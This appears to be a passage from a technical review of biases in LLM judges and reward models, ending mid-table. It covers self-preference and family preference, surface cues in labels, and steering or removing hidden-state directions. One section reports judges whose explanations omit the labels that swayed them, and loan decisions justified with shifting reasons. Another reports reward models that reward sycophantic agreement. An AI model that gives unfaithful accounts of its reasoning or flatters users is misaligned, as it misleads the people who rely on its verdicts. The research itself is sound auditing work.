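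Small differences in error rates take many labels to detect. With 100 labeled answers from each version, about 40 in each group are wrong, which is barely enough to distinguish a specificity of 0.8 from one of 0.6. Detecting a 3-point difference in sensitivity, as in Schultzberg's example, would take at least 900 correct answers from each version. With fewer labels, an auditor may only be able to bound the difference. If we knew only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that example each differ by at most 3 points between versions, the true change could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

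Unequal error rates between versions don't identify the feature responsible, but the trusted labels can help find it. If the judge passes more padded wrong answers than plain wrong ones within each version, and its error rates no longer differ between versions once padding is held fixed, then padding accounts for the gap. The cause could still be something that accompanies padding, and comparing the judge's scores for the same answer with and without padding would help settle this.

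### A few labels as a gate

Evaluators can also use trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues recommend applying one only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. They call this rule a trusted-anchor gate. The anchors are pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger judge has picked the better one.

Xu and colleagues tested the gate on sets of answers from five judges. The correction would help in the sets where the feature was spurious but do harm in those where it reflected real quality. For each number of anchors, they drew the anchors 100 times per set across 60 sets, which gave 6,000 decisions.

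| Number of anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction used when the feature was spurious | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on the share of sets with a harmful correction | 11.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

With 10 or more anchors, the gate never let through a harmful correction in any of the 60 sets of answers. The true error rate could still be as high as 6%, because only the sets count as independent tests, not the 100 draws from each one. If 6% of all such sets led to a mistake, there would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing none in 60.

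The gate achieves this by applying the correction cautiously. With 10 anchors, it left the correction off in 66% of the cases where correcting would have helped, so a closed gate is poor evidence that a judge is unbiased. Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, but an auditor can reuse the result for similar sets.

An open gate is better evidence, but only if the anchors don't have the same bias as the judge. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4, which ranked the answers in Nectar, itself favors detailed answers. Anchors taken from its rankings would tend to keep a length correction off even if the extra detail didn't make the answers better.

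### When surface form predicts the labels

Human labels can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured how well a simple program could predict which answer in each pair was labeled as better in public datasets. The program used only surface properties such as length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and the number of hedges. Random guessing would be right half the time.

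| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was made | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was made | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was made | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no comparable figure. Surface form predicted little about its ratings.

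Chen and colleagues define a label set's validation power as how often people agree with the labels minus how often the best surface-only program does. If the difference is close to zero, a judge's agreement with the labels is almost no evidence that it can assess quality, because a program that can't assess quality agrees with them about as often as people do. They also tested a set whose labels depended entirely on how each text was produced, and surface form predicted 99.6% of them.

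On MT-Bench, the judges in *Reliability without Validity* agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes, excluding ties. That is at least 29 points better than guessing but only about 11 to 18 points better than the surface-only program's 67.4%. The program may do this well because human voters like certain lengths and formats, or because better answers tend to look different. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, so its score is a reason for caution about the labels rather than proof that they are wrong.

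RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a cue can reverse it. Its designers tried to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that a judge couldn't succeed by picking the longer answer. As a result, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, and always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A judge biased toward short answers would therefore score higher because of that bias.

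The reversed cue can also make an unbiased judge look biased toward length. Suppose a judge ignores length and picks the preferred answer 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly. The longer answer is labeled as preferred in 40.3% of pairs, so the judge picks it in 0.8 × 40.3% + 0.2 × 59.7%, or about 44%, of pairs. Comparing the two rates would suggest a slight bias toward length that doesn't exist.

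RM-Bench reduces the problem by including each answer at three levels of style and comparing answers in every combination of styles. Style therefore doesn't consistently favor the better answer, and surface form predicts the labels only slightly better than chance. Before using the labels in other datasets, an auditor can check how well a program predicts them from surface form alone. A program trained on one dataset may not be a good check on another, though. Chen and colleagues could test this on only two combinations of datasets, and in both the program did much worse than on the data it was trained on.

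### Why 21 judges seemed to ignore length

*Reliability without Validity* found very small length effects in MT-Bench. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers in each pair was below 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This result may seem to conflict with labels that correlate with answer length.

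Chen and colleagues contrast this with a set of labels about scientific claims. A rule based only on length reproduced those labels better than the judge did. Both findings can be true because a judge's verdicts can be unaffected by length even when the labels used to check them depend on it.

The correlation is also limited as a measure of bias because it doesn't use labels. If longer answers are often better, a good judge should pick them more often. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and a judge that ignores length is right 80% of the time. That judge would pick the longer answer in 56% of pairs. A judge that picked it in only 50% would show no correlation with length, even though it underrated long answers.

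The near-zero correlations are therefore good evidence against a length bias only if length was also unrelated to quality in those pairs. The surface-only program's success on MT-Bench doesn't show whether it was, because the program used formatting and character patterns as well as length. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would help answer this. If it is also close to zero, the judges' verdicts are no more correlated with length than people's are on this benchmark.

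### What reliability can show without labels

Trusted labels are expensive, so some evaluators use statistics that need only the judge's own verdicts. The simplest is how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same answer, but this misses any bias the judge shows consistently, such as Qwen 3 8B's position bias.

Other statistics come from educational testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. If an answer that satisfies one item tends to satisfy the others, KR-20 is high. The formula is

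KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / Var(T)]

where K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that satisfy item j according to the judge, and Var(T) is the variance in the number of items satisfied per answer. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the judge's verdicts are right.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Because he had assembled the answers himself, he knew which claims were present. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so by this measure the judge looked as good as a perfect scorer.

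The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the items, nearly always because it accepted a claim that was missing. It accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. If these errors had been scattered at random, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. They were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which made the verdicts within an answer more consistent and kept KR-20 above that level. A spurious feature could have the same effect. If a judge accepts missing claims whenever an answer sounds confident, its verdicts on that answer will also be more consistent.

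KR-20 also depends heavily on how much the answers in the test vary. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when all answers were equally likely to contain each claim and 0.68 when that likelihood varied widely between answers. A varied set of answers with a 20% error rate had about the same KR-20 as a less varied set with a 10% error rate.

The dependability index is another statistic, used for tests with a pass mark. It is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision because both range from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of four claims, 96% of the judge's decisions were correct, but its index was 0.74. A scorer that made no mistakes would have a lower index, 0.68.

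The labels also let Zhu see which checklist items produced the judge's errors. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

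## Separating a judge's preference for its own model family from real quality

A judge's bias toward its own answers is called self-preference, or family preference when it extends to related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. An auditor can add padding to an answer or remove it, but can't change which model wrote the answer while keeping the text the same. Changing a label that names the author tests only the effect of the label. Researchers therefore have to compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other answers, which may be better or worse. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 80% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often.

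### Judges that recognize their own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were over 90% accurate. The models that recognized their own summaries best also preferred them most strongly.

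Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, but acknowledge that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove it. Training a model to identify its own summary may also teach it to pick that summary when asked about quality.

The study had no independent measure of quality, so its evidence that the preference was excessive came from comparing pairs of judges. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standard and GPT-4 chose its own summary 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should choose its own 30% of the time. In the study, the two shares added up to more than 100%, which means each judge chose its own summaries more often than the other judge did. This doesn't show which judge was biased, and it may instead reflect different standards for a good summary that each model applied in both writing and judging.

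### Answers with a known result

Using questions with checkable answers removes much of the doubt about quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders. For pairs with exactly one correct answer, the study reports two measures:

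legitimate share = share of the judge's votes for its own answer that were correct

harmful rate = share of the judge's wrong answers that it preferred to a correct one

On math, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time on math and 73% of the time on knowledge questions.

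These results are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs and the judge picks its own answer every time. Its legitimate share is then 95% and its harmful rate is 100%. A high legitimate share may therefore show only that the judge is good at math.

The harmful rate isn't a clean measure of self-preference either, because a model that calculates 12 when the correct result is 15 will probably judge 12 correct no matter who wrote it.

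### Comparing the judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The difference is

excess = Pr(judge picks its own worse answer) − Pr(judge picks another model's worse answer)

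If the judge can't tell which answer is right, both probabilities should be high and the excess close to zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after subtracting the control. The table gives some of the results, with the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
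| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Knowledge | 43.2% | +0.9 | 123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Math | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

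The claim of self-preference holds for Qwen2.5-72B on math, knowledge and code, although the math result is based on only 20 questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, it holds on knowledge and code but not on math. Most of the smaller judges show little or no excess self-preference on math and code.

The 2024 finding about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 does not hold on the same two collections of news articles. GPT-4 picked its own worse summary 49% of the time and another model's worse summary 67% of the time. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favors summaries from its own family, the GPT-4 summaries it marked as worse may have been especially poor, which would make GPT-4 less likely to pick them.

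The judge and the other model can also give different wrong answers to the same question. If the judge chose option C and the other model chose B, the judge may prefer C because it believes C is correct, regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so the judge's belief in its answer probably doesn't explain all of the excess.

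The control also changes the conclusion about reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had lower harmful rates when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. In the controlled comparison, reasoning reduced the excess for some judges but increased it for several Qwen models. Some of the earlier improvement may have come from judges spotting wrong answers better in general.

### Human ratings and other judges as the standard

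Open-ended answers have no known result, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. The analysis fitted the equation

judge's score = a + b · human score + γ · (own answer) + λ · (answer from a relative) + d

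Here a and b vary by judge, to allow for judges that are lenient or respond weakly to quality. The term d adjusts for the quality being rated. The coefficient γ measures self-preference, and λ measures preference for other models in the judge's family.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so a judge from either family could change their order.

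Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. Suppose an unbiased judge measures quality perfectly and writes answers that really are 0.04 better than the rest. If half of the variation in the human ratings is noise, the regression attributes only 0.02 of that gap to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference. The same error would make a weak model appear to underrate its own answers, as Llama 3 8B did. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this statistic can be misleadingly low when most answers get the same high score.

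Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable ratings can inflate their estimates. To check this, they replaced the human ratings with the average scores from one family of judges and removed that family from the comparison, and the estimates stayed similar. Noise also doesn't easily explain the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the study. Controlling for length made almost no difference.

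Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, compared each judge's verdicts with those of the other judges, which they used as the standard. This requires no human ratings but keeps any bias that most of the judges share. Ten models judged one another's answers to 500 prompts. GLM-4-flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave it an average of 18%. GPT-4o gave itself 26%, while the other judges gave it an average of 42%.

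The result for GLM-4-flash is weak evidence of self-preference because random verdicts could explain it. If half of its verdicts matched the other judges' and half were random, it would give itself a win rate of 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 50% = 34%. Random verdicts can't explain GPT-4o's result, because they would have moved its win rate toward 50%. Here GPT-4o underrated its own answers, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that it overrated them. The two studies used different prompts, competitors and standards, so GPT-4o's self-preference may not be a fixed property of the model.

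### When the judge helped train the model

A judge may also favor a model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They trained student models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had two of these teachers compare their students' answers.

Let W_A(A) be the win rate that teacher A gives its own student, and W_B(A) the win rate that teacher B gives the same student. The leakage score is

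½ × { [W_A(A) − M(A)] / M(A) + [W_B(B) − M(B)] / M(B) }

where M(A) is the average of W_A(A) and W_B(A), and M(B) is the same average for the other student. If both teachers give A's student 70%, the score is zero, because they agree that this student is better. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other's 40%, the score is 20%. It needs no quality labels because both teachers judge the same answers.

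With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the teacher pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last result could mean that neither teacher favored its student, or that the two teachers have similar writing styles and preferences.

For the GPT and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that generated the training data.

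| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The preference passed through an intermediate model with little loss, but it was much weaker between related models. However, the judges from a different series were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and if they gave more random verdicts, that alone would lower the score.

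The judges did not need to recognize their students' answers to favor them. When asked to identify those answers, the three judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, about chance or worse. A small trained classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain traces of the teachers.

To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove distinctive style, format or wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.

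| Answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format cut the score for GPT and Gemini by almost half, which suggests that much of the preference came from surface features. But any rewrite by Qwen3-8B could make the two students' answers more alike, so a plain paraphrase would have been a useful control.

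In a separate test with human labels, paraphrasing didn't reduce the bias. GPT-4 judged pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs. Its rate of wrongly choosing that answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. After paraphrasing, the difference was 18.7 points.

### Two families judging each other

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, prove that when all the judges and candidates come from two families, their verdicts cannot separate family preference from quality. Suppose model A comes from one family and model B from the other. If the judges respond equally to quality and ignore position and length, the log-odds of picking A are

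g + b₁ for the judge from A's family

g − b₂ for the judge from B's family

where g is A's quality score minus B's, and b₁ and b₂ are the judges' preferences for their own families.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, both models have a score of 0 and neither judge has a family preference, so the log-odds are 0 and each judge picks A half the time. In the other, A scores 1/2 and B scores −1/2, so A is better by 1. But the judge from A's family marks A down by 1 (a family effect of −1), and the judge from B's family favors B by 1 (a family effect of 1). The log-odds are therefore 1 − 1 = 0 for both judges, and each again picks A half the time. A judge with no family preference would pick A 50% of the time in the first example and 73% in the second.

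More verdicts from these judges would not separate family preference from quality, for the same reason that more comparisons could not separate padding from quality. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives b₁ + b₂, so the verdicts determine the total family preference but not how it divides between the judges. The sums above 100% in the 2024 study and the leakage score also cannot show how it divides.

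Suppose the judge from A's family picks A 73% of the time and the judge from B's family picks A 27% of the time. Their log-odds of picking A are about 1 and −1, so the total family preference is about 2. A judge from a third family can show how that total divides between the two judges. It is related to neither model, so its log-odds of picking A are g.

| Outside judge picks A | Quality gap g | Preference of A's relative (b₁) | Preference of B's relative (b₂) |
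|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 27% | −1 | 2 | 0 |

With three families in a test, each judge can play this role when the other two families' models compete.

Liu and colleagues also fitted family effects to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding a family term reduced prediction error by at most 0.4%, compared with 14% to 23% for a position term. Family preference therefore did little to explain the verdicts overall, but it could still matter for particular judges, since the term applies only when exactly one of the two answers comes from the judge's family.

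### Choosing an outside judge

An outside judge has to be neutral between the two families being compared, and belonging to a third family doesn't guarantee that. *Preference Leakage* shows that a judge can favor a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging and excluding it from the systems under test, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias.

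The outside judge's position bias also matters, even if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues show that averaging the two orders makes a position-biased judge look less sensitive to quality. For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which it picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second.

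Suppose an outside judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, so D is 0.8. If A is better by 1, the judge picks A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is about 60%, instead of the 73% expected without position bias. An auditor who ignored position bias would estimate the quality gap as 0.4 instead of 1, and would wrongly attribute the other 0.6 to family preference in the judge from A's family. Including a position term in the model avoids this error.

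## What the judge's explanations and internal states reveal

Many AI judges explain their verdicts, but auditors can't rely on these explanations to reveal every bias. In experiments, judges often leave out a feature that changed their verdict, and they sometimes mention one that had little effect. With open models, auditors can also study the numbers a judge computes internally and change them to see how the score changes. This can show that something inside the model affects the score, but not that it is unrelated to quality.

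### Labels that judges follow without mentioning

*The Judge Who Never Admits* tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each prompt ended with an invented label for each text, such as a note that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and gave a verdict and a brief reason. The study reports two measures:

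verdict shift = how often the judge picks the first text when it has the favored label − how often it picks that text when it has the other label

acknowledgment rate = share of explanations that mention the label

The table gives the verdict shifts for creative writing in percentage points, with acknowledgment rates in brackets.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over AI author |
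|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts depended heavily on the date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. The author's education appeared in 13% of Qwen's explanations. Even if all of those came from pairs where swapping the labels changed the verdict, at least 82% of the explanations for such pairs did not mention education.

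Explanations of verdicts on factual answers mentioned the labels more often. Education appeared in 76% of Qwen's explanations and 58% of Gemma's, and the date in 57% and 46%. The date still shifted Qwen's verdicts by 32 points and Gemma's by 37, so mentioning a label did not stop it from influencing the verdicts.

An explanation that mentions a feature is also poor evidence that the feature influenced the verdict. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen's explanations and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 3 points at most. That shift is a net figure, though, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.

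The prompt required the verdict before the reason. A judge that follows this order has already chosen its verdict when it writes the reason, which may explain some of the omissions.

### Searching for factors that models leave out

Models also omit influential factors when they write out their reasoning before deciding. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic search for such factors and uses it to test seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. These models were not grading answers, but an auditor could use the same method on a judge.

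A language model reads 30 applications, proposes factors that might matter, and edits many applications to create versions with and without each factor. The test counts how many applications the audited model accepts only with the factor and how many it accepts only without it. If the counts differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction, the factor affects the decision. Another model then reads the audited model's reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. The method reports the factor if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those cases.

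One test changed only the sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and decided that other strengths outweighed the same ratio in the other. Anyone who read only one version would have seen a relevant, plausible reason.

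To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to reduce the number of unmentioned biases. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many as a related model without that training.

The search counts a factor as mentioned even when the model's explanation describes it as irrelevant, so it can miss a factor that did influence the model's decisions. Explanations from Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned loan applicants' backgrounds but described them as irrelevant. Auditors should therefore keep testing features that are described as irrelevant in a judge's explanations.

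A factor the judge doesn't mention may also be legitimate. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Whether this is a bias depends on what the lender wants to measure, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

### Finding a direction inside the judge

At each of its layers, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If a judge reads an answer with and without a cue, subtracting the hidden state without the cue from the one with it gives a direction that describes how the cue changed the judge's internal state.

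Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for such directions. They used answers to 4,500 questions and made favorable and unfavorable versions with seven kinds of cue:

- the model that supposedly wrote the answer
- length
- the opinions of earlier reviewers
- citations
- tone
- claims about revision
- the author's social identity

Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavorable cues generally had larger effects than favorable ones. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.56 points on average, and a note that most liked it also lowered them, by 0.46 points.

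Xu, Li and colleagues then found a direction for each cue in three open models.

1. They kept only the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
2. For both versions of each answer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the score.
3. They summarized the differences as a single direction v, for example by taking a kind of average that resists outliers. They also trained classifiers to separate the two sets of hidden states, which gave similar but not identical directions.

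To test whether the direction affects the score, they changed the hidden state h at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

This is called steering. A positive α should imitate the cue on an ordinary answer, and a negative α should cancel the cue on an answer that contains it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and three unfavorable cues. The middle columns show how far steering moved the score distribution, in points.

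| Cue | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions | Cue's effect removed by reverse steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62% |
| No human revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 52% |

Random directions of the same strength had little effect, so the shifts did not come merely from disturbing the model. Another cue's direction had less than half the effect of the cue's own direction but far more than a random one, so the cues seem to change the hidden state in partly the same way.

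Xu, Li and colleagues chose α to move the scores as far as possible while keeping the judge's output valid and limiting changes to the ranking of answers, so the size of these shifts is not an estimate of the bias. Steering with the bad-review direction moved scores more than twice as much as the bad reviews themselves did. The researchers conclude that changing this direction is enough to change the score, but do not claim that cues usually affect the judge's score through it.

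### Why steering cannot show that a feature is spurious

Suppose we repeat the experiment with arithmetic errors in place of bad reviews. A good judge gives a lower score to an answer with an error, so we could also find a direction from pairs of answers with and without errors. Steering along it would lower the scores of correct answers, and steering the other way would raise the scores of wrong ones. This experiment would also succeed, but removing the direction would make the judge worse. Steering shows that changing the hidden state affects the score, but not whether the score should change.

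Pair selection adds to the problem. Xu, Li and colleagues kept only pairs with large score changes, so a direction may partly represent a low score, whatever caused it. That could explain why the directions for different cues overlap. Comparing these directions with one found from answers that are actually worse would help test this.

People rated answers with and without the cues as about equally good, which was the evidence that the cues were irrelevant. Without those ratings, the steering results would be as consistent with an unbiased judge as with a biased one.

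### Predicting which scores will fall

Xu, Li and colleagues also used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least 1 point because of a cue. Their simplest predictor used only how far the hidden state lay along the directions at each layer. Its AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training, close to its 0.85 on familiar benchmarks. A more complex predictor reached 0.93 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on the new ones.

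A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63, though the comparison is uneven because that model wasn't trained on this judge's past scores. The new benchmarks had new questions but the same seven kinds of cue. The result is therefore good evidence that the predictor works in new subject areas, but it doesn't show that the predictor would detect an unfamiliar bias.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

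If a direction carries a bias, removing it should reduce the bias without making the judge less accurate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. For length, they used correct solutions to school math problems in concise and verbose versions, which averaged 171 and 477 words. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p, which they removed from each hidden state:

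h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h lies along p. For example, if p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h′ = (0, 4). The model then computes its reward from h′.

This test uses correctness as the outside standard. A reward model should score a correct solution above a wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Accuracy, verbose, after removal |
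|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than guessing on concise solutions, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose ones came from a preference for length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often chose a wrong solution over a verbose correct one. Removing the direction reduced the gap for all five models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than 1 point, so the direction seems to have carried little information about correctness in this test.

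Recorded scores alone would have been misleading about how AllenAI-Llama-8B treats length. Its rewards for the answers in RewardBench 2 had a rank correlation of 0.37 with length, which looks like a preference for long answers, but removing the length direction raised the correlation to 0.44. One explanation is that longer answers in the benchmark tend to be better, and the model's penalty for verbosity had partly hidden this. For DeBERTa, removing the length direction lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

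The same method worked well for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the removal, hedging changed no model's average accuracy by more than 4 points.

Fein and colleagues also found a position bias, even though reward models score one answer at a time. The rewards depended on where the correct option appeared in the question's list of options. Removing directions for position significantly reduced this bias in some models but not in others.

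### Biases that one direction cannot remove

Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time.

Removing a direction for agreement with the user also removed useful information. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the removal, down from 36.5%. But correct suggestions helped on only 16.8% of the questions it had originally got wrong, down from 57.0%. Agreeing with a user is right when the user is right, so agreement alone is not a spurious feature. The failed removal showed this problem with how the test had defined the bias.

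A further test supports this reading. A simple classifier could usually distinguish verbose from concise solutions using the models' hidden states, with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00. It was much worse at distinguishing helpful agreement (with a correct suggestion) from harmful agreement (with a wrong one), with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.77. The hidden states apparently contain no single direction that separates the two kinds of agreement.

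Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because removing a few directions can reduce them. They call sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles high-complexity biases. These terms describe how a model represents a feature, so a low-complexity feature can still be relevant to quality.

The evidence for a style bias is also weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under the others. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. But this analysis used existing answers and did not control for quality, so the style may have been more common in better answers.

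### Information about quality that the score leaves out

A judge's hidden state can also contain information about quality that its score does not reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval on four criteria. They passed each judge's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. For each criterion, they kept the features (between 42 and 87) that were active unusually often on summaries that experts rated high or on those they rated low. They then trained a simple regression to predict the expert ratings from these features and tested it on 320 other summaries.

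The table gives agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's features | Qwen's score | Qwen's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
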